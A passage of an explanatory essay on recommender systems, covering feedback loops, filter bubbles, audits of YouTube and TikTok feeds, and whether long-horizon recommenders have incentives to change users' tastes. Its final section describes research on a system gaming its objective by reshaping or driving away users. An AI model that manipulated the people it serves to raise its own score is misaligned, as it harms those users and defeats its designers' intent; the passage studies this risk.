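*Addictive online design* (2026), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers common design features, the psychological mechanisms that make them effective, and the problematic use that "might result". It also covers what researchers know about policy measures, along with gaps and points of debate. The word "might" is reasonable, because Flayelle and colleagues call research on how design features influence users important but underdeveloped. A notable gap for premise 5 is that the experiments on limits and autoplay measured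 how long people watched but didn't test whether they would have picked the same things for themselves. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a feed that plays automatically or to a menu of the same videos, then comparing what they watch and when they leave.

### Delegating an hour and losing one

Even with a perfect record of behaviour, it would sometimes be unclear whether the feed had replaced deliberate selection. Suppose Ana finishes work, decides to spend an hour watching whatever the feed offers, and sets an alarm. Ben is waiting for the kettle to boil when he notices that he is watching a video. He never decided to open the app, but he also stays for an hour.

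The app's log would look much the same for both, since neither searched for anything or compared one video with another. But Ana chose the feed over a film or a walk, knew roughly what she would get, and could stop whenever she liked. She delegated the choice of individual videos. A choice is displaced when the system makes a selection that the person would otherwise have made and never decided to hand over.

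Ana's scrolling counts as delegation only for the time she decided to spend on it. If the alarm rings and she decides another half-hour is worth it, she has extended the delegation. If she ignores the alarm and looks up two hours later, she did not choose the extra time in the same way. The limit experiment suggests this problem is common, since most people who were given a way to make their own limits binding used it. Ana's decision could also become routine. If she has said yes to the feed every night for a year, she may no longer consider saying no.

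It is harder to say what Ben has lost. The feed didn't make him pick up his phone, and people turn on the radio or eat a biscuit without deciding to. If he would have happily agreed to watch videos had someone asked, he may have lost very little. But if he would rather have phoned his sister, he has lost an hour he cared about, partly because of the feed. Earlier sessions helped build his habit of opening the app, and once he opened it, a video was already playing and more followed without a stopping point. An app that opened on an empty search box would at least have required him to think of something to look for.

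So Ben is more likely than Ana to have lost a choice, even if they watched the same videos. Much of his loss comes from how the session started and from the lack of a stopping point. A better recommender would not change either, and it might make leaving harder.

Users' reports fit this distinction. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users. Autoplay and recommendations mainly undermined their sense of agency, while search and playlists supported it. Playlists can also play videos automatically, so automatic play can't be the whole problem. With a playlist, though, someone can decide the order in advance, or at least see it. In design sessions with 13 users, the researchers found that when participants had a specific intention, they preferred interfaces that gave them more agency. Someone like Ana, who has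 no particular video in mind, could reasonably want less control.

A serious objection to premise 5 is that choosing takes effort. Few people want to pick every song at a dinner party, and someone who lets software handle such choices might have more attention left for their work, their friends or a decision about moving house. On this view, counting lost selections is a mistake because most of them weren't worth making.

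The objection is right about many individual selections, but the evidence that people use the saved attention for something larger is less encouraging. In the Netflix experiment, people with better recommendations started watching something on more of their visits, which suggests less fruitless browsing. But total viewing rose by 0.37%, so people spent at least some of the saved effort on watching more. The share of titles that received a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because people cared less about the extra titles.

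Allcott and colleagues found that people paid to cut their use reported better concentration and less distraction, though not significantly greater happiness or life satisfaction. Those people spent less time on their phones altogether, so the result doesn't compare delegated choices with deliberate ones. It is evidence against the idea that time on these apps generally leaves people with more attention for other things.

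The objection also applies better to choosing the next video than to deciding whether to watch one. Each decision to continue is small, but together these decisions determine how long the session lasts and what the person has time to do afterwards. Ana kept the decision whether to continue for herself when she set the alarm. Someone who wants to delegate small choices to concentrate on larger ones has good reason to keep that decision too.

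## How a recommender's output becomes its own training data

Premise 3 is that the feedback loop amplifies the gap between quick reactions and considered choices, and narrows what the system offers. A loop could do both without changing anyone's tastes, because people can react only to what the system shows them. A category that rarely appears gets few clicks, and a system that counts clicks will treat the low count as a lack of interest.

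### Two categories with one click each

Suppose a new user likes cooking and football videos equally, and clicks on every video that appears. Each category starts with one click, and the feed picks the next category in proportion to past clicks:

chance that the next video is about cooking = cooking clicks / all clicks

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Each category starts with one click, so the first video is equally likely to come from either. If it is about cooking, cooking then has two clicks to the other category's one, and the next video has a 2/3 chance of being about cooking. If cooking comes up again, its chance rises to 3/4.

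Over three clicks, the order cooking, cooking, football has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The two other orders with exactly two cooking clicks are equally likely, so the probability of exactly two cooking clicks is 1/4. The probability of three cooking clicks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is also 1/4. One cooking click and no cooking clicks each have a probability of 1/4 too. In general, after n clicks, every number of cooking clicks from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1).

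If the feed chose each video by coin toss, there would be a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of the first 100 were about cooking. With the urn, the chance is only 21%. Each new click changes the share of cooking videos less as the total grows, so the share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 40% chance that one category ends up with more than 80% of the feed, even though the person likes both equally.

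The loop can turn small differences in how people react into large differences in what they are shown. Suppose the person clicks on 50% of the cooking videos that appear and 40% of the football videos. Cooking's share of the feed then moves towards 100%, but very slowly. Total cooking clicks have to grow about 32-fold for the ratio of football clicks to cooking clicks to halve. If the extra clicks come from tempting thumbnails, and on reflection the person would want equal amounts of both, the feed ends up far from what they would choose, even though their clicks differed only slightly from that choice.

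A system can avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by showings, which gives click rates of 50% and 40% for the two categories, however often each has appeared. Real recommenders do something similar when they predict how a person will react to a video, but their estimates are unreliable for videos they have seldom shown.

### Exploration and lock-in

Another remedy is exploration, or showing some videos at random to learn how people react. The table compares feeds with and without exploration. It also includes a feed that squares each category's clicks before comparing them, which favours the leading category more than proportionally. The person again likes both categories equally.

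| How the feed picks a category | Chance that a category with 80% of past clicks comes next | Where the category's share can settle |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to clicks | 80% | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| The same, but at random 10% of the time | 77% | 50% |
| In proportion to clicks squared | 94% | 0 or 100% |
| The same, but at random 10% of the time | 90% | About 5% or 95% |

In the proportional feed, any amount of exploration eventually brings the shares back to one half. A category with 80% of the clicks gets 77% of the next showings, so its lead shrinks on average. But this can be very slow. With 10% exploration, the total number of clicks must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the lead, so a feed that stood at 80% after 100 clicks would need roughly 100,000 to come down to 65%. With 50% exploration, it would need about 400.

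With squaring, an early lead gained by luck becomes permanent. A lead of two clicks to one now gives a category a 4/5 chance of coming next, and there is about a 54% chance that whichever category gets the first click also gets every later one. If 10% of showings are random, the leader still gets about 95% of the feed, and the categories even out only if at least half are random. A system that always plays the highest-scoring video favours the leader even more strongly than squaring does.

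Discarding old clicks doesn't help either. If the proportional feed counts only the last 100 clicks, one category will eventually disappear from those 100 by chance, and without exploration the feed will never show it again.

### What the formal results assume

Real recommenders also learn about each person from other people's choices. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item, favouring those near the top of the list. One recommender ranked items by popularity. Another used matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and uses those numbers to predict how well a user and an item match.

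When the recommenders trained only once, similar users soon overlapped slightly more in what they consumed than they would have with a perfect recommender, but the excess faded. When the recommenders retrained at every step, the excess kept growing without making users better off. The users who benefited least were generally those whose consumption had converged most with that of the user most similar to them.

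In the simulation, people become too much like each other, which is a different effect from the one in the urn, where a single person's feed becomes lopsided. The result also depends on recommenders that don't account for their own influence on the data. In a test that Chaney and colleagues call preliminary, weighting the data to correct for that influence made users better off and less alike.

People with unusual tastes can get worse recommendations for a related reason. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study a recommender that has data on too few reactions and therefore keeps only the strongest patterns. If a minority's tastes differ greatly from the majority's, they form one of the weaker patterns, so the system drops them and shows the minority whatever is popular. In the model, majority users can correct this by deliberately engaging with a niche item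 until the minority's pattern is strong enough to be kept. Of 100 platform users surveyed, 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

Two other well-known results assume that tastes change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, call a loop degenerate if someone's interest in an item drifts without limit from where it began. They prove that this happens if the system keeps showing the item forever and the person's interest always has some chance of rising when above a certain level and of falling when below it.

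Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 items, shown five at a time. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed to the same few items. The fifth picked at random, and interests still drifted towards extremes, but more slowly. Exploration was a less reliable remedy than in the urn. Adding a little noise to a perfectly accurate recommender sped up the degeneration, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest. They found that the best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items.

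Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this theorem treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders assume that someone who likes one football clip will probably like another. Their own model uses matrix factorisation and adds a small drift in taste:

true chance of liking an item = predicted chance + drift

People's tastes drift towards items that the system scores above zero and away from those it scores below zero. They therefore come to like the positively scored items slightly more than the system predicted, so it raises its estimates. Their tastes then drift further, and the system raises its estimates again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where the system detects no preferences at all. Even a slight preference starts the process again.

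The amplification in this model comes entirely from the assumption that tastes move towards what the system recommends, because without that drift the average update is zero. The proof also tracks average updates, so it leaves out the random variation that drives the urn. The model and the urn give the same result for ranking. A recommender that concentrates on its highest-scoring items reinforces people's preferences more strongly, as Facebook (2021) explains in a summary of the work.

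### A campaign that may have retrained a recommender

These models show that a loop can distort a feed under certain assumptions, but not that this happens on real platforms. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook with people whose video feeds contained a lot of borderline nudity. For 37,000 of them, Facebook cut the scores of such videos by 90% for three weeks. Likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, which suggests the feed had been showing them more of these videos than was good even for engagement. The experiment didn't test whether a loop had caused the excess.

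Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report a more direct test in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. It stopped raising them once a user had received one, so the campaign changed at most one video per person, in feeds that average about 400 videos a day.

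The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the second. Eight weeks later, after the boost had ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it got too few reactions to correct the error, as with the trailing category in the urn. The reminders added a little exploration, and the system then retrained on people's responses.

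Several results support this explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the mix of recommended videos shifted towards categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds. People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered them, and this increase was spread across categories. An advertising effect should have been strongest for celebrity-related content. Time spent on live streams, which were not part of the campaign, hardly changed.

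Other results fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.58% over those weeks, from a base of about 2% of the feed, while the share of games rose by 3.89%. The explanation also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

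Habit could also account for some of the lasting effect. Luo and colleagues reply that habit should repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But people may watch different things at 2 a.m. than at noon, so a new habit of late viewing could change the mix too. Freezing the recommender for a random half of the people in the campaign would help separate the two explanations.

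If Luo and colleagues are right, the feedback loop had kept people from seeing videos they would readily watch, and a tiny change in exposure was enough to reveal them. The change made the recommender better at predicting reactions, but it also kept people awake when the campaign was trying to get them to sleep.

### Variety for one person and variety across people

A feed can reduce the variety of items each person sees or the variety seen by the group as a whole. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, give an example with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). If a recommender leads all four to consume both A and B, each person consumes more variety than before, but the group goes from four items to two. Likewise, the simulated users who became too alike could each have consumed a variety of items.

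Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on Spotify with 852,937 people who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the app offered some of them ten podcasts chosen to match the music they listened to. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. The personalised recommendations raised the number of podcast streams by 28.9%.

To measure variety within one person's listening, the researchers used entropy:

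entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₙ ln sₙ)

Each s is the share of a person's listening that goes to one category, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 if someone listens to a single category and about 0.69 if they divide their time equally between two. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations, meaning that people listened to a narrower range of categories on average. Differences between people's listening rose by 6%.

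Entropy was 3.3% lower even when people streamed podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search, so the recommendations may have influenced what people looked for. However, personal recommendations also led more people to try podcasts, so the two groups of listeners were not quite comparable. Holtz and colleagues separately estimate that overall entropy fell by 0.07 among people who would have listened anyway.

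The podcast recommendations stayed the same throughout the experiment, so this narrowing came from personalisation, not a feedback loop. A loop might have narrowed people's listening further or corrected poor guesses about what they liked.

The Netflix experiment is more encouraging. It compared an older version of the recommender with one that engineers kept improving. Aridor and colleagues measured concentration by summing the squares of each title's share of the total. The improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated and viewing 1.2% less concentrated. Viewing moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards the rest of the top half.

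Aridor and colleagues attribute this to a tendency like the urn's. Popular titles generate more data, so a recommender defaults to them when it can't predict what someone wants. Better algorithms need less data to predict that a person would prefer a less famous title. The bottom half of the catalogue barely gained, probably because those titles still produced too little data and had too few potential fans.

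Individual viewers' choices didn't seem to narrow either. The number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, about twice the increase in plays. But the number of titles is a poor measure of how different they are, since someone who watches three crime series instead of one has watched more titles but no more genres. The experiment also compared two recommenders without removing the loop from either, so it shows that better technology can weaken the pull towards popular titles but doesn't measure how strong that pull is.

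Whether a recommender seems to narrow people's choices also depends on what it replaces. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming in France, reports that popular radio stations were usually more repetitive than people's own listening, but often played more songs by less popular artists. On the streaming service, recommendations from algorithms and from human editors could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of user.

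*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these studies, covering more than 100 million users. The researchers placed songs that often share a playlist close together on a kind of map, then measured how widely each person's listening was spread across it. Music that people searched for or collected themselves was typically much more varied than music from personalised playlists and automatic radio stations. People whose listening broadened over time tended to do so by moving away from such recommendations.

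This pattern doesn't prove that recommendations narrow people's listening. A radio station built from one song is supposed to sound like that song, and people whose interests broaden may start searching more as a result. Anderson and colleagues also found that people with varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than equally active people with narrow listening. If variety itself keeps people subscribed, the company has a commercial reason to resist narrowing. But people who like many kinds of music may simply have more reasons to stay.

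## Whether feeds narrow what people see

Spotify's personalised podcast recommendations narrowed what people listened to, but the public mostly worries about narrowing in news, politics and harmful advice. People usually describe this worry using the terms "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "rabbit hole". Many writers treat these as synonyms, although each describes something different and needs different evidence.

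### What would count as evidence

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content produced by personalisation rather than by the user's own selection. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, credit the idea to Eli Pariser, who in 2011 described such bubbles as a harmful consequence of personalised search engines and social media. A narrow feed is evidence of a filter bubble only if it offers less variety than the user would have found by choosing for themselves.

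An echo chamber is a fairly closed group whose members repeat, confirm and amplify the same ideas. A mailing list of old friends can be one without any algorithm. Identifying an echo chamber requires evidence of who talks to whom and how often members hear from outsiders, so one person's feed is not enough. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites a six-week audit of X in which left- and right-leaning users both saw mostly posts from their own side. But people with such feeds may still hear the other side at work or on television.

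A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that becomes more extreme, or more concentrated on one theme, as the user continues. A feed that is 70% politics on both the first day and the fifteenth is not a rabbit hole, because it has not become more concentrated. The recommendations must also cause the trend, so someone who searches for stranger and stranger videos is not in a rabbit hole by this definition. The term has come up in regulators' disputes with platforms, as Holt (2026) reported in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

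### Separating the feed from the viewer

Suppose 70% of the videos in Maya's feed are about football. The figure would be 5% in an unpersonalised feed and 90% if she searched for every video herself. Her feed is wider than her own choices, so she is not in a filter bubble as defined above. However, a study that compared her feed only with the unpersonalised one would report strong narrowing.

Researchers rarely know the figure that corresponds to Maya's 90%. Browsing panels record what volunteers watch, and sometimes what the site recommended to them, but not what they would have watched if the site had recommended something else. Data donation, in which people request their own histories from a platform and give them to researchers, has the same limit.

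Researchers also commonly use automated accounts, or "sock puppets", that follow fixed rules, such as watching every cooking video and skipping the rest. Because the researchers control how each account behaves, differences between the feeds show how the platform responds to behaviour. But the accounts have no tastes, so they can't show what a person would have looked for. An account that watches only far-right videos may also behave unlike almost all real users.

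### Bots that copy real YouTube viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users and had four bots watch the first 60 videos in each, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history, while the other three followed only recommendations. One of these always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked sidebar videos at random, and the third picked homepage videos at random.

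part due to the person's choices = partisanship of the copying bot's videos − partisanship of the following bot's videos

This number was positive for all three rules, which means recommendations did not push right-leaning viewers further right than they went by themselves. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The bots' videos also didn't become more partisan over time, which is evidence against a rabbit-hole effect. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

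The same team measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Some bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to the history of a moderate one. After about 30 more videos, their sidebars looked like those of a moderate viewer. Homepage recommendations also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. Copying the far-right viewer for 120 videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Someone who changes what they watch can therefore change most of their recommendations fairly quickly, although the homepage, which they see before choosing anything, is the slowest to adjust.

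This experiment shows less about the recommender than its headline result suggests, because the people whose histories the bots copied had also been choosing from YouTube's recommendations. Suppose the sidebar offers 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a viewer always clicks one of those three. A bot that picks at random will mostly watch other videos, so the viewer will look extreme by comparison, even though the sidebar supplied every far-right video they watched. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations don't push passive viewers towards extremes, but it can't show that committed viewers would have found the same videos without recommendations.

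In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) report results that seem to suggest the opposite. They trained 100,000 sock puppet accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions. The first homepage recommendation was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for accounts trained on very right-wing videos, and very left-wing 58% of the time for those trained on very left-wing videos. But these accounts had watched only videos from one political position, so their recommendations were more varied than their viewing, as in Maya's case.

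Haroon and colleagues also had the accounts follow the "up next" video 20 times. Matching videos became only slightly more extreme on average. On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), their average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones.

All these results concern YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to reduce the spread of borderline content. Nobody outside the company can rerun the earlier system, so the results don't refute accounts of people being radicalised before then. The change also didn't improve everything. In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues had bots watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory or other misinformation, then 40 debunking it. Watching the debunking videos generally improved the recommendations, though how much varied by topic. But misinformation about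 vaccines was more common than in a similar audit from 2019.

### Changing the recommendations or persuading the viewer

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that altered what YouTube recommended to real people. The 2,142 participants, all frequent users, installed a browser extension for a month. After the first week, the extension began playing videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in a hidden tab for some participants, so YouTube recorded views of videos they had not watched. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. A control group received neither intervention.

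The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news and people to watch more of it, and both increases outlasted the two-week treatment. Political recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives, though the extra news did not detectably change people's attitudes. The banner had no observable effect on what people watched, but people may ignore banners whatever they advertise, so this is only weak evidence that persuasion can't work.

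This result does not fit well with the view that feeds simply reflect taste. The participants had been watching less news than they would accept. Yu and colleagues use the term "interest bias" for a system filling people's feeds with entertainment and leaving out news. Similarly, the late-night reminders on the Chinese video platform revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. It is hard to say whether the lack of news was a filter bubble. People did not seek out more news when a banner suggested it, but they watched it once it appeared among their recommendations, so "the user's own selection" depends partly on what is easy to reach.

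### How far TikTok concentrates a feed

TikTok's feed concentrates quickly on whatever an account responds to. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran bots that were each interested in either gaming or food. Each bot rewatched and liked every video on its topic and followed the creator. TikTok detected the interest after about 66 videos on average for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos and 52% of the food bots' videos matched their interest. The more closely a feed matched a bot's interest, the fewer new hashtags the bot came across.

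Kaplan and colleagues compared test accounts that sought out one topic with accounts that skipped every video. The first group searched for the topic, watched 25 videos, and then watched every matching video in their feeds. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that sought out cooking, against 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the shares were 44.5% and 1.5%.

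Kaplan and colleagues then cloned TikTok accounts by replaying one account's viewing record from new accounts, and made the copies behave differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "Not Interested". The feed therefore does respond when someone loses interest. But when accounts that had skipped a topic for 200 videos began watching it again, the topic returned in 11 of 15 runs, which the researchers call a relapse. TikTok may have kept a record of the old interest, but a new account that watches cooking videos also soon gets many of them, and the test did not include a new account that started watching at the same time for comparison.

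For political content, the pattern depends on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 simulated American users, most of them for 15 days. In one group, each account first watched videos on a single divisive topic, then watched videos on both that topic and cooking whenever they came up. The table gives totals for the eight accounts assigned to each topic.

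| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccines | 126 | Cooking took over by the end |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then gave way to cooking |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed at roughly 60–80% of the feed |

The political accounts saw mostly videos from the side they already favoured, and this did not change much over time. Pecher and colleagues therefore found no rabbit hole, but they sorted videos by side without scoring how extreme they were, so a feed could have moved from mildly to extremely partisan videos without changing the results. A smaller group of accounts liked videos from both sides. Their feeds leaned heavily left from the start and slightly more so by the end, which may reflect American news at the time.

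Bots that like every matching video probably exaggerate how narrow ordinary feeds become. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed histories donated by 347 real users. They estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos people saw were based on their inferred interests. However, they defined personalisation differently from the bot studies, counting a video if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one the person had recently liked.

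More realistic bots may help. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained bots on the recorded habits of two real people and gave them new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 interactions, the number of categories in their feeds had fallen by 20% for one and 40% for the other. When the bots reversed their habits on established accounts, Bilibili's recommendations changed more than those of Kuaishou or Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Because the bots were based on only two people, these differences may reflect those people's habits as much as the platforms.

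### Reranking by language models

Language models can analyse a video's content, so they can match recommendations to a viewer's history more closely than clicks alone allow. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how this would affect political content on YouTube. For each of 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 Americans, they gave a language model summaries of ten videos the person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube then recommended in the sidebar, and asked it to rank the 30 to suit that person.

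One measure was the chance that a video from the viewer's political side would rank above one that wasn't. With YouTube's own order it was 50%, as expected if politics played no part. With the three language models it was between 59% and 71%, in an analysis that focused on right-leaning viewing. Two of the models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, raising their share of the top five from 20% to 35%, with higher places weighted more heavily. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did not do so to a statistically significant degree.

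The effect also appeared with a simpler method, which ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the person's history. This method favoured the viewer's side 69% of the time and also promoted extreme videos. The cause is therefore more likely to be the goal of matching a history closely than the use of language models. When Ghasemian and colleagues also asked the language models to broaden the range of views and demote extreme content, all three models placed extreme content lower than YouTube had. The lists lost most of their improvement in relevance but were still at least as relevant as YouTube's.

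YouTube's 50% describes only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already chosen, so it doesn't rule out a narrow selection. If 25 of them came from the viewer's own side, a random order would still score 50% and the viewer would see mostly that side. The study also doesn't show what people would have watched, since nobody used the reranked lists.

### Small averages and concentrated viewing

Extremist videos make up very little of what Americans watch on YouTube, but a few people watch a lot of them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked what 1,181 American adults browsed, and what YouTube recommended to them, in the second half of 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos.

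Most of these viewers were already familiar with the material. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel accounted for about 85% of views of such channels, and nearly half of the views came through links from outside YouTube. People who had expressed more hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier also tended to watch more.

Chen and colleagues looked for rabbit holes by counting how often people followed a recommendation to an extremist channel or an "alternative" one, their term for channels that present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They then added conditions one at a time.

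| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was in a more extreme category than the previous video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The final conditions exclude people who were already interested, some of whom may have become interested through earlier recommendations. Someone who followed recommendations to an extremist channel in 2018 and subscribed would look like a dedicated fan by 2020. The figures are good evidence that few newcomers arrived this way during the study, but they provide little evidence about how the existing audience formed.

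When so few people do most of the viewing, an average can hide a large effect. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 200 videos a month. Six of them watch 80 extremist videos each, and the other 994 watch 120 between them. Extremist videos then make up 0.3% of all viewing, and the six account for 80% of extremist viewing. Now suppose a new recommender leads each of the six to watch 120 extremist videos instead of 80 and affects nobody else. Extremist content rises from 40% to 60% of what they watch, but the average across all 1,000 people rises only from 0.6 videos a month to 0.84, or about one extra video per person every four months.

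A random sample the size of Chen and colleagues' would contain about seven such viewers, too few to measure their response precisely. Yet 0.6% of YouTube's more than 250 million American users would be about 1.5 million people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this problem by oversampling far-right histories, which made up about 1% of their data but roughly three-quarters of the histories their bots copied in the main experiment. They were therefore less likely to miss a small affected minority.

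Rare recommendations can also reach many people once each. In Haroon and colleagues' audit, channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of accounts encountered at least one. For example, if each of 20 videos has an independent 2% chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of viewers will see at least one, and most of those viewers will see only one.

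The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, looked for the opposite pattern, heavy exposure for a particular kind of user. It set up six TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, which paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, as Faisal (2026) reported in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, including posts that promoted extreme diets and self-harm, according to the group's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. The test shows that such a feed can form within two hours, though six accounts can't show how many boys have one. An average over all teenagers could easily hide such feeds.

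## Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users

Premise 4 is that repeated exposure changes people's tastes or beliefs. A feed could do this by accident, by showing people more of what they already like. It could also do this because people with altered tastes are easier to keep watching, even if nobody at the company intends it. Training a recommender to raise total viewing over several weeks reinforces whatever recommendations tend to raise it, including any that do so by changing people's tastes.

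How much training can reward a recommender for changing its users depends on how far into the future its objective extends. A myopic recommender picks the item with the best predicted immediate reaction, while a long-horizon recommender maximises a total that includes later reactions. Engineers often build long-horizon recommenders with reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its choices to increase the reward it collects over a whole sequence of them.

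### Two videos, two steps

Suppose Lena opens an app and watches two videos. She would watch a gardening video for 3 minutes each time. She would watch a first poker video for only 2 minutes, but it would give her a taste for poker, so she would watch a second for 6.

| First video | Second video | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Gardening | Poker | 3 + 2 = 5 |
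| Poker | Gardening | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Poker | Poker | 2 + 6 = 8 |

A myopic recommender shows gardening both times, because gardening gets 3 minutes at each step and poker would get only 2. A recommender that maximises the total shows poker twice, giving up one minute now to gain three later. Engineers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. Poker then has the higher discounted total if 2 + 6γ is greater than 3 + 3γ, which is true when γ is above 1/3.

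The myopic system can change Lena's tastes too. If she would watch the first poker video for 4 minutes instead of 2, the myopic system would show it, because she would watch a gardening video for only 3. She would then acquire the same taste for poker. But the system would show that video even if poker had no effect on her tastes. The long-horizon system in the table shows poker only because of that effect. Without it, two poker videos would bring in 4 minutes and two gardening videos 6. Tastes also drift under recommenders that do not plan ahead in the feedback-loop models of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues.

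A longer horizon can also protect people. Suppose a clickbait video holds Lena for 4 minutes but disappoints her so much that the next video, whatever it is, holds her for only 1. The myopic system shows the clickbait and gets 5 minutes in total, while the long-horizon system shows only gardening videos and gets 6. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case and notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

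They would say that the myopic system also has an incentive here, because they define an incentive as existing whenever every optimal policy leaves people different from how they would have been if the system had done nothing. A narrower test is whether the system would choose differently if its choices had no effect on tastes. This test is more useful for telling a strategy from a side effect, although the person's tastes may change just as much in both cases.

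### When myopic training fails to hide an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing what individuals like or by driving away the people who are hardest to predict.

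An incentive to change users is called "present" if changing them would improve the system's score. It is "revealed" if the training method would lead a system with enough capacity and data to learn the behaviour, and "pursued" if the system actually does it. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive hidden because it scores only the current step, and the benefits of changing users arrive later.

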